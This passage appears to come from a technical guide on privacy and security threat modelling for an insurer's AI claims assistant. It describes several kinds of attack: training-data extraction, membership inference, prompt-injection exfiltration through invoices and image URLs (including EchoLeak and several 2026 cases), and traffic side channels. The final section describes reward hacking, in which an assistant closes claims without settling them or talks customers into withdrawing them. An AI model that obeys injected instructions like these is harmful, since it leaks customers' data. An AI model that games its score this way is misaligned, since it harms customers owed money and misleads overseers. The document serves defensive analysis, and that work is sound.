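| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 76.8% | $2.44 | No |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | 70.3% | $8.16 | No |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 4.0% | $1.37 | Yes |

Ahmed and colleagues used different settings for each model, so the table does not rank them. Most of their other experiments recovered 10% of a book or less, and they recovered nothing from a novel published after the models were trained, as expected. When they checked again in December 2025, after giving the companies 90 days to respond, the procedure still worked on some systems.

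Fine-tuning can make a model reveal more of its training data. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr fine-tuned ChatGPT through its public interface and then extracted pieces of *New York Times* articles. The articles were not in the fine-tuning data, so the model must have memorised them earlier. If the insurer lets partners fine-tune their own versions of the assistant, it should assume they will have a better chance of recovering claim letters.

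Researchers disagree about how much fine-tuning improves extraction. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that fine-tuned commercial models can reproduce up to 85–90% of a copyrighted book. Cooper rejects this figure because it counts matches of only five words, while claims of extraction usually require at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words. The experiments could generate around a hundred times as much text as the book contained, and the prompts included detailed summaries of the passages being tested, so some five-word matches would occur without any memorisation. Cooper has developed rival measures, but his objection is convincing, especially since the paper doesn't test books the models had never seen for comparison. He accepts that some of its other results, with matches hundreds of words long, are genuine, and he thinks it very plausible that fine-tuning could reveal a great deal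 of memorised text.

None of these experiments shows how likely a claim letter is to leak. Famous books appear many times in training data, in whole or in quotation, while a letter may appear only once. But the insurer's fine-tuning set is small, and models are often trained on such sets several times over. The experiments with books do show that a model can store hundreds of pages nearly word for word, so the insurer can't assume the weights are too small or too jumbled to hold its letters.

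### Membership inference

The probability a model assigns to a record is, on its own, a poor test of whether the record was in the training data. A routine letter will have a high probability even if the insurer never trained on it, and a strange letter may have a low one even if it did. The likelihood-ratio attack deals with this by comparing the model's probability for a record with the probabilities that other models, some trained on that record and some not, assign to it.

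The adversary trains a number of **reference models** in the same way as the target. Half of the training sets contain the record $z$ and half don't. He measures each model's loss on $z$, which gives him a range of losses to expect from models that trained on the record and another range from models that didn't. Then he measures the target's loss $s$ and computes

$$\Lambda(z) = \frac{p(s \mid z \text{ in the training set})}{p(s \mid z \text{ not in the training set})}.$$

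A ratio well above 1 suggests that the developer trained on the record. The adversary sets a threshold and calls a record a member if its ratio exceeds it. The threshold determines the **true-positive rate** (TPR), which is the share of members he correctly identifies, and the **false-positive rate** (FPR), which is the share of non-members he wrongly calls members.

Defenders should judge an attack by its TPR at a very low FPR, because average accuracy can understate how well it identifies individuals. Suppose an adversary tests 100,000 people, of whom 1,000 have a letter in the training set. An attack with a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 40% correctly flags 600 claimants, but it also flags 39,600 people who never made a claim, so the list is nearly useless. An attack with a TPR of 5% and an FPR of 0.01% flags 50 claimants and about 10 other people. Its average accuracy across members and non-members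 is only 52.5%, compared with 60% for the first attack, but it exposes 50 people with considerable confidence.

Researchers often summarise results with the **AUC**, the chance that an attack ranks a randomly chosen member above a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. The AUC has the same weakness as average accuracy, but it is useful for comparing experiments.

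Researchers have disagreed about whether membership inference works on large language models. Several papers reported an AUC of about 0.8, but they used text from before the model's training cutoff as members and newer text as non-members. An attack can do well on such a test just by recognising newer text. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan et al., 2024) found that existing attacks often barely beat guessing when members and non-members come from the same source. Reference models for a large language model are so expensive that most researchers had done without them, so it remained unclear whether the task was too hard or the attacks too weak.

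Hayes and colleagues trained more than 4,000 models, with between 10 million and a billion weights, and used 128 as references in each of their main attacks. Under ordinary training conditions, with one pass over the data, the attack clearly beat guessing, but the AUC stayed below 0.7 at every size. Larger models were not consistently more vulnerable. The highest AUC, 0.699, was for a model with 85 million weights, while the AUC for the largest model was only 0.553.

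Attacks were much more successful when a model trained on the same data more than once. Against a model with 44 million weights, the attack's AUC was 0.620 after one pass over the full dataset and 0.744 after two passes over half of it, although both runs processed the same amount of text. Against a model with 140 million weights, the AUC rose from 0.573 after the first pass to 0.797 after the tenth.

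Hayes and colleagues also looked at the 1,000 records that the attack most strongly identified as members of one model's training set. Of these, 713 were members, but that share is high partly because half of all the records in the experiment were members. If only one candidate in a hundred were a member, an identification based on the same evidence would be correct about 2.4% of the time. None of the 713 was practical to extract, since even the easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. Membership inference and extraction therefore need separate tests, and passing one is weak evidence about the other.

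These results largely settle the dispute for models that see their training data once. Strong attacks find a real but modest signal, and few adversaries have the resources to run them. Whether this holds for today's leading models remains uncertain, because they are far larger than the ones in the experiment and the AUC didn't follow a steady trend that could be extrapolated.

The insurer is worse off than a company training a general model. A rival insurer has plenty of its own claim letters, and if it knows which open model the assistant is based on, it can fine-tune 128 copies for a tiny fraction of the cost of training them from scratch. The signal may also be much stronger if the insurer made several training passes over its letters.

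### Removing data, limiting its influence and blocking output

The strongest protection is not to train on the sensitive data. The assistant can learn how to write about claims without real names, policy numbers or bank details, so the insurer can replace these with placeholders before training and leave out letters it doesn't need. This works against every attack and reduces quality only slightly, but automatic tools miss some details, and a letter about a very unusual accident may identify the claimant even without a name.

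Removing duplicates also takes little effort. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee and colleagues (2021) found that models trained on deduplicated data produced memorised text about ten times less often. The insurer should also look for near-duplicates, such as a letter and the reminder that repeats most of it. A standard paragraph that appears in every letter is less of a concern because it contains no personal information.

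For the sensitive material that remains, **differential privacy** limits how much any one record can affect the outcome of training. Let $M(D)$ be the model that a randomised training procedure $M$ produces from dataset $D$, and let $D'$ be the same dataset with one record added or removed. The procedure is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for all such pairs and every set $S$ of possible models,

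$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta.$$

A small $\varepsilon$ means that training gives almost the same distribution of results with or without the record. The term $\delta$ allows for a tiny probability that the guarantee fails. In practice, the training program limits how far a single record can move the weights at each step, then adds random noise to the combined update.

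The definition leads directly to a limit on membership inference. Let $S$ be the set of models for which the adversary would say "this record was in the training set". If the record was in fact in $D$ and not in $D'$, the probability on the left is his true-positive rate and the one on the right is his false-positive rate, so

$$\text{TPR} \le e^{\varepsilon} \times \text{FPR} + \delta.$$

This holds for every attack, including attacks not yet invented and attacks by someone who has stolen the weights. If the adversary accepts an FPR of 0.1% and we ignore $\delta$, then with $\varepsilon = 2$, $e^\varepsilon$ is about 7.4 and he can identify at most about 0.74% of members. With $\varepsilon = 8$, $e^\varepsilon$ is about 2,981 and the formula allows a TPR of 298%, so it sets no limit. Actual attacks may do much worse than the formula allows, but with $\varepsilon = 8$ the insurer would have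 to rely on tests because the guarantee would no longer be useful.

The guarantee also depends on what counts as one record. If the insurer protects each letter with $\varepsilon = 2$ and a customer has three letters in the set, the guarantee for the customer weakens to $\varepsilon = 6$, and the limit on the TPR rises from 0.74% to about 40%. The insurer should therefore treat all of a customer's letters as one record.

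Differential privacy limits extraction in the same way. Suppose a model trained without a customer's letters would write his account number once in a billion attempts. With $\varepsilon = 2$, a model trained on them would do so at most about 7.4 times in a billion, again ignoring $\delta$. Differential privacy does little against property inference, because the share of psychiatric claims hardly depends on any one customer.

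The noise makes the model worse. Google's VaultGemma (2025), which has a billion weights, is the best-known language model trained from scratch with differential privacy. Google used $\varepsilon = 2$ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, and reported that the model was roughly as good as models trained without such protection about five years earlier. The insurer should lose less quality, since it would add noise only during fine-tuning and would start from a model that already writes well. But with only a few thousand letters, the noise may still hide much of what the insurer wants the assistant to learn, so it should compare the protected assistant with an unprotected one before deciding to use it.

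Blocking verbatim output is the weakest of these protections. A filter compares each answer with the training data and blocks any long exact match. It needs few resources and is worth having, but Ippolito and colleagues (2022) argued that it gives a false sense of privacy, because models also memorise text in slightly altered form. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) gives the example of a semi-colon in place of a comma. The filter would let that version through, and a reader would learn just as much from it.

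Near-copies are common. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, found that 1.42% of the Wikipedia passages they tested on OLMo 2 32B were extractable word for word, and 2.57% were extractable when they allowed small differences. Some passages had no measurable chance of appearing verbatim but a more than 85% chance of appearing nearly verbatim. The insurer could make its filter block near-copies too, but it would then block more harmless answers, and no comparison of wording will reliably catch a paraphrase. An adversary who notices that the filter has blocked something can also use that as evidence for membership inference.

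The insurer can also stop returning the model's probabilities through the interface, with little loss because most partners need only the answers. The likelihood-ratio attack uses the probabilities that the model gives to a text, so an outsider would have to estimate them from many samples, which is much harder for a long letter.

### The entry for the claim letters

The insurer needs two threat entries for the same letters, because the adversaries and tests differ. The figures below are invented and assume 20,000 letters from 15,000 customers. The extraction test will produce some false alarms, so a person has to examine each letter it flags. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, about 20 of the 20,000 letters would score above all the held-back ones even if the model had memorised nothing. The limit in the membership test is slightly above the theoretical 0.74% to allow for chance. A result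 far above that limit would mean that the insurer had applied differential privacy incorrectly.

| Field | Extraction of a letter's contents | Inference that someone made a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Asset | The confidentiality of injuries, payments and other details in the letters | The confidentiality of the fact that a person's letters are in the set |
| Adversary and access | An employee of a partner firm, who knows how the insurer's letters usually begin and can send 2,000 requests a day | A rival posing as a partner, with its own claim letters, the money for 128 reference models and a good guess at the letter |
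| Route | He sends typical openings many times and collects the continuations | It compares the assistant's response to the letter with the responses of its reference models |
| Guardrail and its place | Before training: placeholders for identifying details, and removal of duplicates. During training: differential privacy with $\varepsilon = 2$ per customer. At the gateway: a filter for exact and near copies, and an alarm for repeated openings | Before training: removal of letters the assistant doesn't need. During training: differential privacy with $\varepsilon = 2$ per customer. At the gateway: answers without probabilities |
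| Test | Before each release, a tester calculates the probability of the sensitive details in every letter and in 999 held-back letters. He flags a training letter if it scores above all 999 and has at least a 1% chance of coming out in 60,000 attempts. The test fails if a reviewer confirms a leak | Before each release, a tester runs the likelihood-ratio attack with full access to the model. The test fails if he identifies more than 1% of customers at a false-positive rate of 0.1% |
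| Residual risk | A paraphrase may pass the filter, and an unusual accident may identify a claimant without his name. The head of claims accepts this in writing | An ideal attack could identify about 110 of the 15,000 customers while wrongly naming one outsider in a thousand. The head of claims accepts this in writing |
| Event that triggers review | New letters, more passes over the data, a new base model, or permission for partners to fine-tune | Any of the same changes, or an interface that returns probabilities |

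## Sensitive information in a model's output

The insurer puts private information into the assistant's context in nearly every conversation, so the assistant would handle such information even if it had never been trained on claim letters. **Output leakage** happens when the assistant discloses sensitive information from its context, through an answer or an action, to someone who has no right to it.

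Published lists often draw the boundary more widely. OWASP's *LLM02:2025 Sensitive Information Disclosure*, an entry in a list of ten risks for language-model applications, covers leaks from both training data and the running application. This grouping suits a list of harms, since a customer whose address leaks doesn't care where the assistant got it, but it doesn't help the insurer choose a guardrail.

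Suppose an employee of a partner firm asks about a claim, and the reply includes another customer's home address. The address was in a letter used to fine-tune the model and also in a file that the system retrieved. To find the source, a tester can replace the address in the file with an invented one and repeat the question. If the model gives the invented address, it is copying from the file, and if it gives the real one, it has memorised it. The tester should also ask the question without the file, because a model that copies from the file when it is available may also have memorised the address.

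If the address came from the file, the insurer can fix the leak today by stopping retrieval from fetching that file for this user. If it came from the weights, changing file permissions won't help. The insurer should have replaced the address with a placeholder before fine-tuning, and now has to fine-tune again without the address. If it came from both, the insurer needs both fixes.

### How the wrong information gets into the context

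Some secrets are in the context from the start. A developer may write the system prompt to include a database password that the assistant needs for a tool, or a rule such as "never discuss another customer's claim". OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* advises developers not to treat the system prompt as a secret or as a security control. Anyone who obtains the password can use it without going through the assistant, and users can work out many of the rules without seeing the prompt, from what the assistant refuses to do. The insurer should keep the password in the program that runs the tool, where the model can't read it, and have the claims system enforce the rule.

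SC Media's *OWASP's playbook for preventing AI data leaks* presents the advice very differently, as guarding the system prompt like an access key. Making a prompt hard to obtain does no harm, but if the insurer would be in trouble if its prompt leaked online, the prompt contains something that should be kept elsewhere.

Retrieval can add information that the user shouldn't see. OWASP's *Runtime conventional security threats*, a chapter of the AI Exchange, recommends assuming that anything the system retrieves can end up in the output. The user therefore needs permission to read every document retrieved for the answer. When a partner logs in, the insurer's own program should attach the partner's identity to each search, so that the database returns only fragments of files the partner may open. The model can write the search terms, but it shouldn't supply the identity, because a user could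 get it to supply someone else's.

Permissions copied into the search index can go out of date. If a partner loses a client on Monday and the insurer updates the index on Friday, the partner can read that client's files for four days too long. Checking the live permissions at every search avoids this, although it may slow the answers down. When the insurer erases a file from its archive, the file's fragments stay in the index until somebody removes them, and perhaps in backups for much longer. The insurer therefore needs a record of which fragments came from which file.

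Leaks between customers are a particular worry when their data is stored together. OWASP's *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses* calls for strict partitions between groups of users in a shared database. An agent's memory needs partitions too, and is easier to overlook. Suppose a claims handler tells the assistant to remember that the insurer suspects a customer of fraud. If all sessions share one memory, the assistant may retrieve the note weeks later while talking to that customer or another one. OWASP recommends controlling which agents and sessions can read and write each partition, and recording who wrote each entry. The insurer could give each customer a partition and keep staff notes in a separate partition that customers' sessions can't read.

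None of these leaks requires an attacker. That may help explain why incident data support the second-place ranking of sensitive information disclosure in OWASP's 2026 list more clearly than the first-place ranking of prompt injection. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, disclosure was the only entry on which the community's vote fully agreed with incident data. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports relatively few recorded incidents of prompt injection. That count may be too low, though, because a successful injection can leave the victim with nothing to report.

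### Embeddings are readable

To find relevant fragments, the insurer's system converts each one into an **embedding**, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and stores it in a vector database. It converts the question into an embedding $u$ as well, and looks for fragments whose embeddings $v$ point in nearly the same direction. A common measure is the cosine similarity

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert},$$

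which is close to 1 when the directions almost coincide.

**Embedding inversion** reconstructs the original text from such a list of numbers. OWASP cites results ranging from recovering about 50–70% of the words in sentence embeddings to reconstructing 92% of short inputs exactly. Newer attacks don't require training a model for the particular program that made the embeddings. A fragment of a claim file may be longer than those short inputs, so its reconstruction could be patchier, but a recovered name and diagnosis would be enough to do harm.

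Stealing the vector database is an ordinary data theft that doesn't involve the model's output. The guardrails for output leakage still have to cover it, because the database holds the same secrets as the context and companies often protect it less. OWASP warns that companies often rate such a theft as minor because "only the embeddings leaked". The insurer should treat it as a theft of the files themselves, which may also change whether it has to notify the authorities under data-protection law. It should protect backups of the database just as carefully, and treat sending embeddings to an outside service as sending the text. Adding noise to the embeddings reduces what an attacker can recover, but also makes the search worse.

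Sensitive data can leak in transit as well as from storage. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) describes an eavesdropper who intercepts the embeddings of search queries and reconstructs personal data from them. In the insurer's case, the eavesdropper could learn what a customer asked without seeing a claim file.

### The lethal trifecta

Prompt injection lets an outsider cause a leak deliberately. It works because the model receives everything as one sequence of tokens and can't reliably tell the insurer's instructions from instructions in a document. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", calls the three conditions for such a leak the **lethal trifecta**: attacker-controlled text, access to private data and a way to send that data out.

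Suppose a fraudster submits a claim and hides instructions in the attached invoice for the insurer's assistant to collect other claimants' bank details and email them to him. The assistant can read invoices, open customers' files and send emails, so the attack might work. The table compares the insurer's options for removing one of these three abilities.

| What the insurer removes | How it could do so | Why the bank details don't reach the fraudster | What it loses |
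|---|---|---|---|
| Text that the attacker controls | A separate program extracts only dates and amounts from the invoice | The assistant never receives his instructions | The assistant can't use the invoice's description of the damage |
| Access to sensitive data | While the invoice is in the context, the assistant can open only the file for that claim | The assistant has no other claimant's details to send | The assistant can't compare the claim with other claims |
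| A way to send data out | The gateway blocks outside links, images, web requests and emails to unknown addresses | The assistant may follow the instructions, but nothing leaves | Staff have to send unusual messages themselves |

These measures stop only this kind of theft. Even with the outgoing channels closed, the hidden text could cause the assistant to approve an inflated claim. Limiting the assistant to one file also leaves that file exposed, which matters if the attacker is a garage that wrote an honest customer's invoice.

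The insurer has far fewer options when the attacker is a partner with a login. The partner's question is the attacker-controlled text and the reply is how information leaks, so the insurer can't remove either without ending the service. It can only limit what the assistant may open for the partner. That makes the access check at retrieval the most important guardrail against output leakage.

For defending against outsiders, Willison thinks the channel through which data can leave is generally the easiest of the three to remove without making the system far less useful. Most of the vendors whose products he has followed fixed reported attacks by closing such channels, though their experience also shows that it is hard to find them all.

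### EchoLeak and the cases of 2026

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security discovered that an outsider could steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that reads a company's emails and documents, by emailing an employee. They called the attack EchoLeak. The attacker had no account at the company and could not query Copilot directly (Reddy and Gujral, 2025). The email contained instructions written to look like normal business text.

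When the employee later asked Copilot a question, the system retrieved the email along with internal documents. Copilot then put confidential details into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's software automatically requested the image, which sent the details to the attacker without the employee clicking on anything.

The attack got past Copilot's classifier for injected instructions, its filter for removing outside links, and a browser rule that limited where images could come from. The browser rule failed because it permitted a Microsoft service that could pass requests on to outside addresses. Reddy and Gujral argue that a hard separation between outside emails and internal documents could have blocked the attack. That is plausible, but their argument is based on the attack's design, not on an experiment.

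Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and published it the next month as CVE-2025-32711. There was no evidence that anyone had used it against customers. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5.

Reddy and Gujral regard EchoLeak as the first known use of prompt injection to extract data from a production AI system, but *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a very similar attack on the same product, which Microsoft fixed in July 2024. Both attacks began with an email and ended with data hidden in a link. The earlier attack required the user to click the link, so EchoLeak's main novelty was that it worked without a click.

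A related attack called ShadowLeak affected ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail. The request that carried the data out came from OpenAI's servers, so the user's browser and the company's computers might have no record of it. OpenAI fixed the problem in August 2025. An insurer that rents a hosted agent can't assume that all outgoing data will pass through its own gateway.

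Willison describes several more demonstrations from 2026. In January, the security firm PromptArmor tested Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general-purpose agent, which by default could contact only a list of approved sites. The list included Anthropic's own service, so an attacker could have files sent to his account there. In May, a demonstration showed that Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email the user's own inbox without approval. Opening the email could load an outside image and leak data in the request for that image.

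Under a stricter rule, Claude's web-reading tool could open only addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned, or that were linked from pages it had already opened. In July, Ayush Paul showed that a hostile site could extract private information through the assistant's choice of links. He obtained a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since removed the tool's permission to follow links on pages it has opened.

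These demonstrations don't measure how often criminals succeed, but they suggest checking whether an outsider could read anything sent to each destination on a permitted list. The insurer might find that a shared file service fails this check. The insurer should also send the assistant's emails as plain text, so that opening one can't load an image.

OpenAI introduced a similar guardrail for ChatGPT, called Lockdown Mode, in June 2026. It limits outgoing network requests but doesn't stop injected text from reaching the model or distorting an answer. Willison likes the approach because it doesn't depend on an AI system recognising an attack. He infers that ChatGPT's default settings don't protect robustly against a determined attacker. OpenAI's head of security recommends the mode for people at elevated risk and acknowledges that it makes ChatGPT less useful.

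### What encrypted traffic reveals

An eavesdropper may learn something about a conversation without decrypting any of it. Assistants often stream an answer in pieces as the model writes it, and encryption hides the content of each piece but not its size. The encryption these services generally use lengthens each piece by a small, constant amount.

In *Whisper Leak*, Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether an eavesdropper could identify a conversation's topic from the sizes and timings of encrypted packets. The eavesdropper might be an internet provider, a government or someone on the same café network. The researchers mixed 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal with 11,716 unrelated questions, recorded the encrypted replies from 28 models, and trained classifiers to recognise the topic.

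The results were projected to a setting with 10,000 ordinary conversations for every one about money laundering. For 17 of the 28 models, the classifier found 5–20% of the money-laundering conversations without flagging any ordinary ones (100% precision).

The 100% figure is much less certain than it looks. For several models, precision falls to 10.5% when the classifier has to find half of the target conversations. A single false alarm in a test with about 2,340 ordinary conversations would give that result:

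$$\frac{0.5}{0.5 + 10{,}000 \times \frac{1}{2{,}340}} \approx 10.5\%.$$

"100%" probably means that the classifier raised no false alarms in a test of roughly this size. If its actual false-alarm rate were one in 2,340, such a test could easily show none, and precision at 20% recall would be only about 4.5%. McDonald and Bar Or recommend a conservative reading, and they tested only one topic. Still, the classifiers clearly picked up a signal, and an eavesdropper could improve the odds by watching the same person over many conversations.

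Countermeasures helped only partly in the tests on GPT-4o mini, where they worked unusually badly. McDonald and Bar Or measured the classifiers by the area under the precision–recall curve, where 100% is perfect. Adding random text to each piece reduced this from 97.5% to 92.9%, sending five tokens at a time from 98.2% to 94.8%, and inserting dummy packets from 98.1% to 93.3%. OpenAI and Microsoft now add random text, and McDonald and Bar Or think it probably removes the practical risk from current attack techniques.

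A customer asking about psychiatric treatment might care a great deal about this leak. The insurer could send each answer all at once, padded to one of a few standard lengths, if customers will accept a short wait.

Response times can also leak information between customers. McDonald and Bar Or describe earlier work by Zheng and colleagues on services that reuse stored computation when two prompts begin the same way. Reuse makes replies faster, so an attacker who shares the server can test guesses about other people's prompts by timing the replies. Giving each customer a separate cache would prevent this but make the service somewhat slower.

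### Should the model decide who may know what?

OWASP argues that developers must not delegate authorisation to the model, because such checks have to be deterministic and auditable. If the claims system blocks access to a file, it will do so however the user phrases the request, whereas training the model to refuse does not guarantee this.

Willison makes a similar objection to products that claim to catch "95% of attacks", which he considers a failing grade in web security. If a filter misses 5% of attempts independently, the chance that at least one gets through is 51% after 14 attempts and 92% after 50. With a filter that catches 99%, an attacker needs 69 attempts for an even chance of getting one through. This calculation leaves out a benefit of filters, since every blocked attempt can also raise an alarm. If somebody reads the alarms, the insurer has many chances to notice an attacker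 who needs 50 attempts.

The best recent evidence for relying on models comes from Anthropic's tests of auto mode in Claude Code, its coding agent. Auto mode decides whether to allow an action without asking the user each time. Willison reports that Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test it on 72 prompt-injection scenarios that Anthropic hadn't seen. None of the 720 attacks on Anthropic's three newest models succeeded. In another test, with 1,053 paid developers, Anthropic replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the developers refused it, while auto mode would have blocked 89% of the commands.

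These results seriously undermine any plan to have a clerk approve every email, but they are weaker evidence for leaving access decisions to the model. If the 720 attempts were independent, the true success rate would probably be below about 0.4%. But if attempts within a scenario tend to succeed or fail together, the 72 scenarios only support an upper limit of about 4%, and an attacker can look for a scenario that nobody tested. Auto mode also missed 11% of the dangerous commands. Willison accepts that it is better than constant human approval, but he wants more independent confirmation and still prefers to keep harmful data and tools out of an agent's reach.

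The insurer already knows which partner may open which file, so it gains nothing by asking a model to judge this. Other decisions are less clear. When the assistant writes to a garage about a repair, it may need to read the whole claim file, but the garage needs only the registration number and the agreed price, and should not be told about the driver's injuries.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of **contextual integrity** describes this kind of case. Under this theory, a flow of information is appropriate if it fits the norms of the setting, which depend on who sends what about whom, to whom and on what terms. File permissions don't capture these norms, so the insurer depends partly on the model's judgement in this case.

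It can test that judgement with pairs of invented cases that differ only in the recipient, such as the same description of injuries emailed to the garage and to the hospital treating them. The tester should count details that the assistant wrongly withholds as well as those it wrongly sends, since an assistant that never discloses anything would get a perfect leakage score but be useless. For routine emails, a fixed template avoids the problem. The garage's template could have fields for only the registration number and the price.

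An output scan can catch some of the remaining mistakes. OWASP prefers an independent check of the output to instructions in the system prompt. A scan that only looks for policy numbers will also flag a customer's own number in a letter to him. The insurer can improve the scan by blocking only numbers that don't appear in files the user may open. It then acts as a second access check if retrieval fails. It still won't catch a description like "the teacher in Leeds whose back operation went wrong", which identifies someone without a name or number.

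The guardrails compare as follows:

| Where the guardrail acts | What it stops | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Before the context: leaving out secrets the assistant doesn't need | Any leak of those secrets from the context | Leaks of the information it does need |
| At retrieval: checking the user's access rights | Disclosure of other people's files, by accident or on request | Misuse of files that the user may open |
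| At the outgoing channels: limiting links, images, emails and web requests | Most attempts by an outsider to have data sent to him | Leaks in the reply, or through a permitted destination that an outsider can read |
| On the output: scanning for personal data | Known names and numbers in a recognisable form | Paraphrases, encoded text and descriptions without identifiers |

### The entries for customers' files

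The insurer needs separate entries for a partner who asks for another firm's files and for an outsider who plants instructions in an invoice. The figures are again invented. The tests check what enters the context and what leaves the network, because an assistant that refuses in one test might not refuse the next time.

| Field | A partner obtains another firm's customer file | An outsider has customers' data sent to him |
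|---|---|---|
| Asset | The confidentiality of customers' files | The confidentiality of customers' files |
| Adversary and access | An employee of a partner firm with a valid login | A claimant or garage with no login, who can submit documents |
| Route | He asks about a customer of another firm; retrieval ignores his access rights; the details appear in the reply | Hidden text in an invoice tells the assistant to collect bank details and send them out in an email or web request |
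| Guardrail and its place | At retrieval: a check of live permissions, using the identity from the login. In memory: a partition for each customer. On the output: a scan for identifiers from files he may not open | At retrieval: access only to the file for the claim in question. At the gateway: no outside links, images or web requests, and emails only to addresses already on file |
| Test | Before each release, a tester logs in as one partner and asks 500 questions about another's invented customers. He repeats some after deleting their files. The test fails if any forbidden fragment enters the context | Before each release, a tester submits 200 invoices with planted instructions and tries every permitted destination. The test fails if another claimant's data enters the context or any data reaches an outsider |
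| Residual risk | If the claims system records the wrong permission, the assistant will disclose the file. The head of claims accepts this in writing | Planted text may still distort the assessment of the claim, so a clerk checks every payment above £500. The head of claims accepts the risk below that amount in writing |
| Event that triggers review | A new source of documents, a shared memory, or a change to how the insurer stores permissions | A new tool, a new permitted destination, or a move to an agent that runs on a supplier's servers |

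## Reward hacking as a threat with no outside attacker

The insurer's "case resolved" score can cause harm without an attacker, because closing a case is much easier than settling it. **Reward hacking** means getting a high score from a grader without doing what the grader's designers wanted it to measure. It can happen during training, when the score shapes the weights, or during a test of a finished model.

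### Four explanations for a wrongly closed case

Suppose a clerk finds a case that the system lists as resolved, although the insurer never paid the customer the money it owes. The table gives four possible explanations, each of which needs a different fix.

| What happened | What it is | What the insurer should fix |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant misread the policy and rejected a valid claim | An honest mistake | The assistant's knowledge of policies |
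| The instructions were to close as many cases as possible, and the assistant closed this one | A badly specified goal, faithfully pursued | The instructions |
| An employee of a partner firm changed the record to improve his firm's figures | Tampering by an outsider | Access to the case system |
| The instructions were to settle claims properly, but closing cases early had raised the assistant's score in training | Reward hacking | The score, and the protection of whatever computes it |

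The clerk can't tell from a single case whether the assistant made a mistake or hacked the reward. Across many cases, mistakes should go in both directions, so the assistant would also leave open some claims that it had settled, whereas reward hacking raises the score. The insurer could also change the score so that it no longer rewards early closures, and then train the assistant a little further. Hacks should then become rarer, but if the assistant was misreading the policy, it would probably continue to do so.

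The boundary between reward hacking and a badly specified goal is harder to draw, because it depends on what the insurer could expect the assistant to understand. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that looks up an existing proof, which is fine if the user just wants a proof but is cheating if the user is assessing the agent's own ability. The paper counts violations of common-sense expectations as cheating, even if nobody wrote those expectations down. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests leading AI models, defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. METR's definition is easier to apply, but nobody can list every dishonest strategy in advance. The insurer should at least write down what a properly settled claim is.

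The assistant might also raise its score by editing the case record or the program that computes the score. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) treats such **reward tampering** as a special case of reward hacking. It describes the line between tampering and other hacks, often called reward gaming, as somewhat imprecise, because a score could in principle penalise tampering like any other behaviour. The distinction still helps in choosing guardrails. Permissions can stop the assistant from editing the scoring program, but not from writing to customers and closing cases, which its job requires.

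### When is a score hackable?

Skalse and colleagues compare **policies**. A policy $\pi$ is a complete rule for behaviour, which gives the probability of each action in each situation, so two versions of the assistant are two policies. Let $J_R(\pi)$ be the expected score of a policy under the insurer's automatic score $R$, and $J_{R^*}(\pi)$ its expected score under $R^*$, which measures what the insurer really wants. The pair of scores is **hackable** if the set of possible policies contains some $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for which

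$$J_R(\pi) < J_R(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{R^*}(\pi) > J_{R^*}(\pi').$$

In other words, some change of policy raises the automatic score and lowers the true one. Here is an invented example with 100 claims.

| Outcome for a claim | Automatic score $R$ | True score $R^*$ | Careful assistant | Hasty assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settled properly | 1 | 1 | 70 claims | 60 claims |
| Closed without a proper settlement | 1 | −1 | 0 claims | 35 claims |
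| Passed to a clerk | 0 | 0 | 30 claims | 5 claims |

The careful assistant averages 0.70 on both scores. The hasty one averages $0.60 + 0.35 = 0.95$ on the automatic score but only $0.60 - 0.35 = 0.25$ on the true one. Training that compares the two assistants by their automatic scores will favour the hasty one.

The insurer might try to correct the score by giving −1 whenever a customer reopens a case. If half of the customers whose cases were wrongly closed reopen them, those cases average 0, and the hasty assistant's score drops to 0.60, below the careful one's. But the hasty assistant could talk the same 35 customers into withdrawing their claims. Customers who think they have no claim don't reopen their cases, so the automatic score returns to 0.95.

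Skalse and colleagues prove that such repairs can never be complete if the assistant may follow any policy, including policies that choose at random. The two scores are then unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them is the same for every policy. For example, let $x$ be the share of claims settled properly and $y$ the share closed wrongly. The true score is $x - y$, and the insurer uses a nearly perfect automatic score, $x - 0.9y$. If $x$ rises from 0.70 to 0.795 while $y$ rises from 0 to 0.10, the automatic score rises from 0.700 to 0.705 but the true score falls from 0.700 to 0.695. Any difference in how the two scores weigh the outcomes allows a trade of this kind.

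The example also shows why the definition is too strict to be the insurer's standard. A loss of 0.005 counts as much as the hasty assistant's loss of 0.45, and a policy counts even if training would never find it. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) makes the first objection in general terms, calling the requirement clearly too restrictive, and adds that a score should count as a proxy only if it was reasonable to begin with. For example, if an insurer rewarded its assistant for insulting customers, the resulting bad service would not count as reward hacking.

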